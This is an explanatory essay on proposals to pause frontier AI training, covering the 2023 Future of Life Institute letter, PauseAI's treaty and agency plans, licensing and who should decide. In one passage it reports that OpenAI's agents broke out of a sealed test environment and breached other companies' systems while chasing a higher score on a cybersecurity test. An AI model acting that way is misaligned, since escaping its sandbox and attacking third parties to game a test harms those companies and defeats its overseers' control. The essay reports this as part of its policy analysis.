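# Public proposals to pause AI: who should decide whether more capable models may be built

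## What does it mean for society to decide whether an AI model may exist?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Since March 2023, open letters, campaign groups and research institutes have called on these developers to stop training more capable models, or on governments to make them stop. The fears behind these calls range from mass unemployment to AI-assisted weapons. The gravest is loss of control, meaning that people might be unable to correct a future system's behavior or switch it off.

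Most of the calls for a pause also claim that society should decide whether a developer may train a model. Today the developer's own management nearly always has the final say. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that began the debate, objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". In practice, society would decide through a legislature, a regulator or a body that several governments set up by treaty. People can agree or disagree that society should decide, however dangerous they think AI is.

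### How a frontier model comes to exist

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of building an AI model. A developer first gathers and cleans a huge amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the strengths of the connections inside it) when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers count the total number of arithmetic operations, called training compute, in FLOP (floating-point operations). In post-training, the developer refines the model with chosen examples and rewards for good outputs, alternating between refinement and testing until the results are satisfactory. The experts estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds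 of millions of dollars.

Release comes last. The developer can keep the model for its own staff, sell access over the internet while the weights stay on machines it controls, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

A trained model exists, and people use it, before the public sees it. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how AI speeds up AI research, describes a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not announce until April. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as they would have without any AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. A ban on release would not have prevented this use. Nor would it prevent accidents during testing. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma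 as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken out of a sealed test environment, got onto the internet and breached the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test.

A ban on training would take effect before any of that can happen, but the deciding authority would have to rely on forecasts, because nobody can test a model that does not exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Deciding after training would let the authority test the model, but it would still have poor information, because the same report finds that tests before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

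For legal purposes, it helps to distinguish the points at which a government could intervene. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) identifies three: training a model, releasing its weights, and opening access to it through an API, the interface that lets other companies' software use the model. The pause proposals aim mainly at training, but the boundary of "training" is unclear. Much of the recent gain in capability has come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and a rule about large pre-training runs would miss both.

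### The default is permission

In the United States, where most of the leading developers are, a company may train any model it can afford unless a law forbids it, and no federal law does. The company therefore decides, and anyone who thinks a particular model is a mistake has to persuade either the company or the legislature.

A company that wants to build a nuclear power plant must first present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant will be acceptably safe, and it may not build until the regulator is satisfied. AI developers, by contrast, can go on training models if Congress does nothing.

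*Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump issued on 2 June, directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Section 3(c) puts the default for AI in writing: the order does not authorize a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" on the development or release of new models. The president could not lawfully have imposed one through this order anyway because, as the law journal Just Security pointed out, that would have required either an existing statutory power, which the order does not invoke, or a new act of Congress.

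Other American rules leave the default in place. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which are duties for a company that has already chosen to build. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord the White House and six AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

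Developers sometimes stop training on their own. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told interviewers the July breach had forced the company to pause its model training. No law required the pause or set the terms on which training could resume.

Release has moved further from the default than training has. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the general launch waited for approval, which came in July. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, objects that the president took this power without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. The government had still not published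 the framework in October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

All of these restrictions applied to models that already existed, and neither company needed permission to start training its next one. It is also a stretch to say that society, and not just the state, is deciding when an official rules on models one at a time under rules the public cannot read.

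### Pause, moratorium, prohibition and licence

People who argue about stopping AI use several words interchangeably. "Halt" can serve as the general word for any stop on training, but the other words should be kept distinct because they differ in who acts and how the stop ends.

| Measure | Who imposes it | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Anyone, including the developer itself | Temporary, with or without a fixed end date |
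| Moratorium | A government, or several by agreement | Temporary, like any pause |
| Prohibition | Normally a government, or several by agreement | No end date; it lasts until stated conditions are met |
| Licence to train | A regulator with legal powers | A standing rule; developers apply for each model or training run |

The 2023 letter called on developers to pause voluntarily, and on governments to institute a moratorium if the developers would not.

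A prohibition differs from a moratorium mostly in its lifting condition, meaning what must be true, or what the parties must agree, before a halt is relaxed or ended. A moratorium with an end date can expire without anyone paying attention, but lifting a prohibition requires somebody to establish that its conditions have been met. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of lifting condition for agreements that cap training compute. Meeting a relaxation condition raises the cap by a step, while meeting a termination condition ends the agreement permanently. A halt can therefore be loosened several times without ending.

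Licensing would let training continue but require approval for each run, so it is not a halt. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how a government might introduce licensing gradually. Companies would first have to notify the government of planned frontier runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a safety case like those used in the nuclear industry, with evidence about expected capabilities, information security and plans for testing. Eventually, they could need the regulator's approval before training, as is already required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

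Licensing has had some unexpected supporters. OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful frontier models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested a scheme like the Food and Drug Administration's approval process for new medicines. The tech industry and other parts of the White House objected, as CSIS recounts in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

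The difference between a licence and a prohibition can be small. A regulator that rejects every application has in effect imposed a prohibition, and a prohibition that exempts approved models works as a licence. David Manheim's *What's in a Pause?* (2023) proposed such a prohibition. Every country would pass a law banning, from 2025, the training or deployment of any system larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, unless an international body with the power to reject the system had reviewed it first.

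### Five questions for any proposal

Manheim complained that it means little to agree or disagree with a policy that has no details. Anthropic later made a similar point, saying that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A slightly longer list of details makes it easier to distinguish the proposals.

1. Who decides? This asks for the deciding authority, and for who appoints it.
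2. What is covered? The answer is a scope test, a rule that says which models or training runs fall under the halt.
3. What lifts the halt? A date, a scientific finding and a vote are very different answers.
4. Who bears the burden of proof? Either the builder must show that a model is safe, or the objector must show that it is dangerous.
5. What happens if nobody decides? Panels deadlock, and legislatures run out of time.

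Take an invented proposal of two lines:

> From 1 January, nobody may train an AI model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP.
> The ban ends when experts agree that such models are safe.

The proposal doesn't specify who the experts are, who would appoint them or how they would vote. Whoever decides these things will hold much of the power over whether a model may be built.

The scope test looks better because it is a number, but the proposal does not specify whether to count pre-training and post-training together. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pre-training and another 2 × 10²⁶ for post-training, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁷ is over the limit, even though each run is under it.

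The lifting condition is expert agreement. Finke wants such a condition to be accurate, so that it tracks whether the risk has fallen, and verifiable, so that everyone can see when it has been met, but observes that there is generally a tradeoff between the two. Expert agreement is fairly accurate but hard to verify, because people will dispute who counts as an expert and how many dissenters are enough to prevent a consensus.

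The burden of proof falls on the builders, since a sceptic on the panel need only remain unconvinced. Changing a few words in the second line would shift that burden to the objectors: "The ban ends after two years unless experts agree that such models are dangerous."

Finally, suppose the panel never meets or splits evenly. Under the original wording, the ban continues indefinitely. Under the rewritten one, training resumes after two years. In both versions, the party with the burden of proof also loses if the panel makes no decision, but a law could answer the last two questions separately. For example, it could require builders to prove safety and still treat an application as granted if the regulator has not answered within 90 days.

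The present American arrangement also answers all five questions, though nobody designed the answers as a set. The developer decides whether to train. No model is covered, so there is no pause to lift. The objector bears the burden of proof, and if nobody decides anything, training goes ahead. Manheim argues that inaction is "as much of a choice as the most extreme response" and needs justifying like any other choice.

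### The proposals by date

- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes its letter for a pause of at least six months.
- 29 March 2023: the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs.
- May 2023: Joep Meindertsma founds the campaign group PauseAI in the Netherlands.
- 16 September 2023: Manheim proposes national bans on large models that no international body has reviewed.
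- October 2025: the Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.
- November 2025: Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute publish a draft treaty that would cap training compute.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.
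- 28 July 2026: more than 1,200 employees of AI companies sign "Pacing the Frontier", which asks Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
- Week of 30 November 2026: three members of Congress release a draft SAFE AI Act, which would let a federal body limit how fast capabilities grow, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

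## What did the 2023 six-month letter ask for, and of whom?

The Future of Life Institute published its letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with a few outsiders, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. The central request of the roughly 600-word letter is that all developers immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter says the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if developers cannot arrange the pause quickly.

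The Future of Life Institute did not name any government, define "quickly" or specify who would judge that the voluntary pause had failed. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, its staff explained that AI research in general could continue, that products already on the market could stay there, and that the request concerned only the very few companies able to train such models.

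### Why ask the companies first?

The institute asked tech leaders to decide to stop, just after writing that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

The two statements are compatible, because one can accept a company's decision to stop while denying it the authority to proceed. "Such decisions" refers to the four questions just before it: whether to let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of civilization. A company that stops training does not decide any of these for everyone else, and it can start again if the public turns out to want the model. A company that goes ahead may settle some of them permanently.

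Asking the companies was also practical, because in March 2023 they could have stopped a training run at once and no American regulator had the power to make them. OpenAI had already written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the institute replied that that point had come. The institute's staff also believed that developers would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

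The letter's weakness is that tech leaders would still, in effect, decide whether to proceed after the pause, though with experts rather than alone. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which "independent outside experts" would audit and oversee. None of these people would hold elected office or answer to anyone who does. A separate paragraph says developers "must work with policymakers" to speed up the creation of regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, liability rules and other measures. That work would happen in parallel, and the pause does not depend on it, so a developer could resume training under rules it had helped to write before any legislature had considered the matter.

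Developers would have to help draft the protocols, since they know most about how their models work. But they might bargain for rules that their next model already met. The outside experts are there to prevent this, but the institute did not specify who would choose them, whether they could outvote the developers, or whether the same people could help write the protocols and then audit them.

The FAQ's precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had voluntarily halted the experiments, and they and government experts used the conference to prohibit some and design rules for the rest. The letter proposes something similar. But the institute also described AI developers as "locked in an out-of-control race". If that is right, developers have a strong motive to write lenient rules, and the analogy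 is weaker than the institute suggests.

### The three standards

The letter covers AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but does not say how to measure power. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that it was unclear what counted as more powerful. The Future of Life Institute answered that most researchers consider the total computation in a training run a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, though it did not propose a number.

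A compute threshold would have been hard to choose, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. The Future of Life Institute's policy brief *Policymaking in the Pause* (12 April 2023) relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4 took about eight times as much compute as the next largest model, Minerva. If that is right, a company that had trained a model with as much compute as Minerva could have increased its compute several times over without breaking the pause. A blog post from the time, *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, objects on similar grounds that the letter mainly targeted OpenAI and gave its competitors time to catch up. The FAQ responds to a related worry about other countries by saying that six months is not long enough for them to catch up.

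The letter also says that companies should develop powerful AI only once "we are confident" that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, and that this confidence should grow with the size of the potential effects. Suppose a model would speed up drug research but put most translators out of work. Whether its effects are positive depends on how much weight patients get relative to translators, and no laboratory test can settle that. This is the letter's best argument for giving the decision to society, but the institute never defined "we".

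Finally, the protocols should ensure that systems following them are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The phrase comes from criminal law, where it is the standard the prosecution must meet, and here it puts a heavy burden of proof on the builders. In a footnote the institute claims ample legal precedent, but its example is a weaker standard, a principle of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". If testers find nothing alarming in a model but cannot explain how it works, a regulator might well decide that the risk is reasonable but could hardly conclude that no reasonable doubt remains. GPT-4 would probably have failed the letter's standard, given the institute's view that nobody could understand or reliably control such systems, yet the letter did not ask for GPT-4 to be withdrawn.

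### If six months had passed with no protocol

"At least six months" sets a minimum and no maximum. Suppose every developer had stopped on 1 April 2023 and the talks on protocols had collapsed by 1 October. The letter could be read as letting anyone resume, because the minimum had passed, or as letting nobody resume, because the sentence about confidence still applied. The government fallback would not apply, because it covers only a failure to enact a pause quickly, and developers had enacted one. Nobody has the job of choosing between the readings, so each developer would choose for itself. Once one resumed, the others would be under pressure to follow.

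The Future of Life Institute's descriptions of the pause differ on how long it should last. Its FAQ describes a pause "for 6 months", while its brief says developers should pause "until they have protocols in place" that ensure safety beyond a reasonable doubt. In September 2023 the institute's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that models more powerful than the existing ones had to wait until they could meet agreed safety standards. That amounts to a prohibition, and someone who signed the letter in March could fairly have believed they were endorsing something much shorter.

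### What the policy brief added

The brief makes seven recommendations to governments, which apply "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call". It is much more specific about public bodies than the letter is, and recommends that each country set up an AI agency following a plan by the economist Anton Korinek. The agency would choose the threshold above which models fall under its oversight, based for example on compute or the number of people affected, and could change it as the technology changed. It would also require impact assessments and have the power to act on the risks they revealed.

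Independent auditors would test general-purpose models and models trained with large amounts of compute for dangers such as use in weapons. A developer could not deploy a model without the auditors' certificate. To get one, the developer would have to show that it had taken appropriate measures, and disclose any remaining risks "deemed tolerable". The burden of proof would stay with the developer, but allowing tolerable risks is a much weaker standard than requiring safety beyond a reasonable doubt.

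These audits take place after a model is trained but before it is released. For training itself, the institute wanted governments to make access to large amounts of specialized computing power conditional on a comprehensive risk assessment. It chose computing power because governments can measure it more easily than talent, data or algorithms, and because the supply chain is highly centralized. Governments would monitor data centers. Companies selling chips or cloud computing would have to check who their customers were, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to unauthorized large training runs.

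It is not clear who could refuse a developer permission to train a model. The recommendation requires the developer to complete an assessment, but does not mention anyone approving it. Yet chips can report "unauthorized" runs only if somebody authorizes the others. If a regulator may reject a weak assessment, the developer needs a licence to train and the state decides whether to grant it. If filing the assessment is enough, the developer still decides.

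None of the seven recommendations is a moratorium, which the letter had called on governments to impose if developers refused to pause. The institute still called a pause necessary in its conclusion, but it did not tell policymakers how to order one. The other recommendations cover legal liability for harm, leaked models, funding for safety research and the labelling of AI-generated content.

### The objections

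The letter calls for a verifiable pause, but the institute did not say who would verify it or how. Developers train models in data centers that outsiders cannot enter, so a company that had secretly continued would have looked much like one that had stopped. Benjamin Kuipers, a University of Michigan computer scientist who signed the letter, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because companies did not trust each other to stop. He said this to Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students who contacted 143 early signatories for an MIT course project, *Why They're Worried*.

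The brief's monitoring scheme is the institute's main answer. In an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Tegmark added that data centers are big enough to detect from space. A satellite can show that a data center exists but not what it is running, and the rest of the scheme needs governments to compel chip makers and cloud companies to cooperate. Developers could have invited auditors voluntarily, but each would still have had to trust that its rivals were showing the auditors everything.

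Six months also looked too short, and the institute more or less agreed. It conceded in the FAQ that the coordination it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and in the brief that governments might not fully achieve its recommendations in that time. It defended the pause as a start, which would channel political will and "hold the moving target still" while policymakers laid foundations. The pause would not have stopped all progress, because the letter put no limits on making better chips or on most research into better algorithms. A developer that resumed after six months might have caught up on much of the delay, so the institute's defense works best if somebody extends the pause, and the letter did not make anyone responsible for extending it.

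Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Writing in TIME, he granted that six months would be better than nothing, but argued that the important danger begins when AI becomes smarter than humans, not when it becomes "human-competitive", the letter's term. He thought nobody could calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie, and that a developer might cross one without noticing. This is a serious problem for any pause with a fixed end date. Yudkowsky's alternative, an indefinite worldwide moratorium, would have attracted far fewer signatures. James Koppel, who did sign, told Struckman and Kupiec that models more powerful than GPT-4 were not safe to develop at all, but he saw the letter as an attempt to get as many people as possible behind some common ground.

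Other critics thought the letter drew attention to the wrong dangers. The institute's first citation for the risks of AI was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about large language models. On 31 March its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, published a statement against the letter. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The summary of *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute, describes the harms of AI as "real and present" and attributes them to what people and corporations do with automated systems. It therefore calls for regulation that concentrates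 on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, likewise thought hypothetical long-term risks distracted from regulation needed immediately.

Mitchell also told Reuters that the letter's narrative benefited the institute's supporters. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* noted that the institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave about €3.5 million. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms, signed the letter.

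The Future of Life Institute replied that it cared about present harms too, that the two concerns were not mutually exclusive, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against such harms. This answers the charge of indifference, but the critics were making a claim about attention, which is limited even among people who care about both. The evidence on that claim is mixed. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found that public debate in the following months had focused intensely on the social, political and economic risks of generative AI, which is roughly what the critics wanted, but it also describes preparations for a British government summit "aimed specifically at frontier AI". Neither the critics nor the institute wanted to leave matters to the companies, but they disagreed about what governments should regulate first.

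### What happened

The institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, and its website later showed 31,810. Struckman and Kupiec report more than 50,000 within two months, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's count. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. The institute admitted in the FAQ that people had maliciously added names after the letter leaked early, and said it had since improved its checks.

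No major developer announced a pause after the letter, and Gizmodo (2023) called the supposed pause "more like a firing gun". Anthropic's spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate" ways of making AI development safer, but made no commitment. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. Hurst (2023) reported in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* that Meta released Llama 2 and Anthropic presented Claude 2 in the six months after the letter. Neither model was clearly more powerful than GPT-4, so these releases did not necessarily break the letter's terms. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he was describing the company's own schedule. He did not promise to keep to it, and outsiders had no way to check.

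One signatory, the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, thought the letter had given cautious companies some cover and probably slowed them a little, though he admitted this was impossible to know. The Decoder, a news site, later concluded that the letter had not affected the industry's pace.

Few of the people behind the letter seem to have expected a pause. Almost none of the 37 signatories who answered Struckman and Kupiec had signed with much hope of one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", but valued the letter as the first public statement from many tech leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield wanted to reach regulators, because he thought a thousand signatures would change nothing by themselves. The sample is small and self-selected, but Tegmark's account is consistent with it. "I was never expecting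 there to actually be an immediate pause," he told Albergotti in September 2023. He said the main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

By that measure the letter did well. It was cited in a US Senate hearing and received a formal reply from the European Parliament, according to Hurst. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, disagreed. He told Axios that the letter's authors had been "virtue signaling" and had undermined their credibility with the developers whose cooperation they needed.

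Tegmark told The Guardian that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause, but "no company can pause alone". If so, an appeal to developers could have worked only if they had all agreed to stop together. After six months, Tegmark wanted the state to act instead, through an "FDA for AI" modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines, first in individual countries and then internationally. Albergotti pointed out that a drug already exists by the time the agency sees it, and that waiting until a dangerous AI exists might be too late. Tegmark replied that governments also regulate research on dangerous viruses before anyone has made a new one.

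The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) also turns to governments. The institute wanted them to register large accumulations of computing power and to require a licence for deploying powerful systems, which developers would get only by proving that the systems were safe, secure and ethical. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, also wanted political leaders to be technically and legally able to halt development when it became dangerous. But the licence would still have come after training. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another signatory, complained in the same document that no new laws had passed.

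Twelve months after the letter, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, welcomed the European Parliament's approval of the AI Act and President Biden's executive order directing developers to share safety test results with the government. But the companies had, if anything, sped up, and were spending billions on larger models while lobbying against regulation. Aguirre concluded that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside" and addressed the demand to lawmakers.

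## What does PauseAI demand, and who would give permission to train?

PauseAI is a network of volunteer groups that protest and lobby for a halt, and it directs its demands mainly at governments. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the six-month letter. According to Longterm Wiki, Meindertsma now chairs the board and Maxime Fournes is chief executive. The group has little money for what it is attempting: da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, put its total spending over three years at under $600,000, across more than 15 countries. (PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders.)

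PauseAI publishes its demands in a short proposal, which it revises from time to time. The version of 9 October 2024 calls for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control (PauseAI, 2024). Because this pause has no end date, it is a prohibition.

### The treaty and its agency

PauseAI wanted governments to agree on a treaty at a summit, and wrote that all 193 UN member states needed to sign it. If the treaty depended on every signature, any country could block it or demand something in return for signing, even one with no AI industry.

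PauseAI's proposed treaty would set up an international AI safety agency "similar to the IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency). The new agency would approve or refuse both new training runs above a certain size and model deployments, and would hold periodic meetings on the progress of safety research. A company in California would therefore need the agency's permission to train a model above that size, even if Congress and the president approved.

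PauseAI's agency would have much more power than the comparison to the IAEA suggests. IAEA inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but each country's own regulator gives permission to build a reactor. PauseAI's agency would also do some inspecting, since the treaty calls for verifying that nobody carries out forbidden training runs, but the IAEA is not a precedent for giving an international body the final say over what a company may build.

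PauseAI did not specify who would appoint the agency's leaders, how they would vote, or whether a developer could appeal a refusal. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is more specific and has an Executive Council that starts with the United States and China, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Da Rui and Fournes explain that PauseAI typically leaves writing policy to groups such as MIRI and ControlAI, and sees its own job as creating the public demand that would let a policy pass. That division of labor is reasonable for most of the technical detail, but it works less well for the agency's membership. Whoever picks the members largely determines which models get built, and a supporter might care about that more than anything else in the proposal.

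### Permission from a billion parameters

Developers would need the agency's approval to train models above a certain size, for example 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, mostly its weights). The ban starts far higher, covering general AI systems with more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or capabilities that their developers can expect to exceed GPT-4's.

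The two parameter lines are a factor of a thousand apart, and the proposal works differently on either side of the upper one:

| Planned general model | Permission to train | What the builder must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 billion parameters | Not needed | Nothing |
| Above 1 billion parameters, but under all three of the ban's lines | The agency's approval | Not specified |
| Over any of the ban's lines | Forbidden, with an exception for safe systems | That safety "can be guaranteed" |

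PauseAI proposes a licence to train models in the middle band. The agency would review models as small as OpenAI's GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019 and which almost nobody considers dangerous. PauseAI gives no standard for these reviews, so the agency could approve or refuse nearly everything and still be consistent with the text.

PauseAI does not explain why the lower threshold is so low, but its longer-term concerns suggest a reason. It expects training costs to keep falling and worries that a new algorithm could suddenly make training much more efficient. An agency that already saw the smaller runs would be more likely to notice such a jump.

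The wording also covers systems that PauseAI probably didn't mean to include. PauseAI says that the ban does not target narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, but the approval requirement applies to "AI models above a certain size", with no exception for narrow ones. A hospital training a 2-billion-parameter model to read scans would escape the ban but, on a plain reading, would still need an international agency's permission. The clause on approving deployments has no size threshold.

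PauseAI does set a standard for deployment, which is that a model must have no dangerous capabilities. Independent testers would look for these by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make the model do harm. The list of dangerous capabilities could change as AI advances. A model capable of the July 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents would presumably fail. PauseAI says such tests are not enough on their own, which is one reason it also wants control over training.

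### What if the system is safe?

For systems above the ban's thresholds, the builder bears the burden of proof. PauseAI's standard, "can be guaranteed", is if anything stricter than the 2023 letter's "beyond a reasonable doubt". PauseAI accepts that nobody may ever meet it, because researchers may never solve the alignment problem (how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its builders intend), and it may be unsolvable. In that case, PauseAI says, "we should never allow training of such systems".

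This sentence does not change how the ban would operate, because training stays illegal as long as nobody can guarantee safety, whether the problem is impossible or just unsolved. But it makes clear to potential supporters that the ban could be permanent. Someone who hopes that advanced AI will cure diseases might accept a ten-year delay but object to a permanent ban.

PauseAI's next condition is that AI be built and deployed only under "strong democratic control", even if people learn to make it controllable and safe. It argues that a superintelligence is "too powerful to be controlled by a single company or country". Completely solving alignment would therefore not, on its own, give a developer the right to train.

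A controllable superintelligence does what its controllers want, so the better the safety research goes, the more depends on who the controllers are. Testing cannot show whether they ought to have that power. The requirement of democratic control prevents governments from leaving the decision to a panel of engineers, which they could in principle do if safety were the only condition.

PauseAI did not define democratic control in 2024, and the treaty it proposed would be an agreement among governments, many of them unelected.

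### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The version of 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025), kept the agency, the 1-billion-parameter example, the guarantee and the requirement of democratic control. These parts changed:

| | October 2024 | February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The measure | "a pause" | "a temporary pause" |
| What it stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Training of the most powerful general AI systems |
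| Capability line | Expected to exceed GPT-4 | Expected to score above 86% on MMLU |
| The treaty | All UN member states must sign | No single country can veto it; the US and China are crucial |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86% on it, so PauseAI kept roughly the same threshold when it removed the model's name. The word "temporary" is harder to reconcile with the rest of the text, which still says that training should never be allowed if alignment is unsolvable.

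The new treaty process is a bigger change. Three AI safety summits had produced nothing legally binding, and PauseAI now thought that ordinary treaty-making was too slow and too easy to veto. It asked for a fast process that no single country could block but that would also have "buy-in from all countries". These goals seem hard to combine. If the involvement of the US and China is crucial, either can stop the treaty by staying away, whatever the voting rules are.

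By 5 April 2026, PauseAI (2026) had named the agency the AI Safety Agency and added a veto for the countries that sign. A "sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" could block the deployment of a superhuman AI system even if it was safe. The coalition could also object to details, such as the system's instructions or the values its developers had instilled in it.

This partly explains what democratic control would mean. Suppose the agency is satisfied that a system is safe, and its developer plans to have it advise central banks on interest rates. If forty countries disliked the economic assumptions in its instructions, they could block the system if they had enough votes, without having to show that it is dangerous or even that the assumptions are wrong.

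Who could block a deployment depends heavily on how many votes are enough and how they are counted. If every country has one vote, a coalition of small states could overrule countries with most of the world's people. If votes are weighted by population, India and China could come close to blocking a deployment by themselves. Either way, governments would cast the votes, so the veto would spread power among states without necessarily giving any to their citizens.

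The veto over deployment also comes late. A superhuman system could be very useful to its owner without being on sale, as Mythos Preview was before its announcement. The veto would protect other countries from such use only if "deployment" included use inside the company.

PauseAI's longer-term ideas would require academics and chip designers, as well as AI developers, to ask for permission. If training a superintelligence ever costs only a few thousand dollars, monitoring a few large data centers will no longer work, so PauseAI suggests considering limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms and on improving computer hardware. In 2024 and 2025, it compared a ban on publishing algorithms to the existing bans on illegal pornography. In the 2026 version, it uses a much better comparison, biosecurity, where it says limits on publishing dangerous research have been quite effective.

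### Why should one country go first?

PauseAI says that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", especially the United States, or California specifically. But it adds that nobody can expect countries or companies to give up a competitive advantage for long unless others pause too. PauseAI goes further in its *Theory of Change*, saying that it does not expect any single country to pause.

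Urging a government to do something you expect it to refuse is not contradictory. PauseAI also has some reasons to think a pause in one country would be worthwhile even if it could not last. It says it singles out the US because virtually all the leading AI companies are there, so an American law would cover most of the field at once. (This was truer in 2024 than it is now that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build frontier models.) California's legislature could act without waiting for Congress. Treaties often start with a small group of countries that others join later. Da Rui and Fournes agree that pausing unilaterally is "no long-term answer", but argue that the disadvantages of refusing controls grow as more countries adopt them.

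The main question is whether other countries would follow the first pause or use it to get ahead. PauseAI cites as precedents the treaties that banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Neither treaty required any country to give up much, because manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs and armies had plenty of other weapons. These precedents are less encouraging for AI because, as PauseAI itself says, companies can make a lot of money and countries can gain a lot of power by being first to a new AI. PauseAI also concedes that a pause can backfire if governments carry it out badly.

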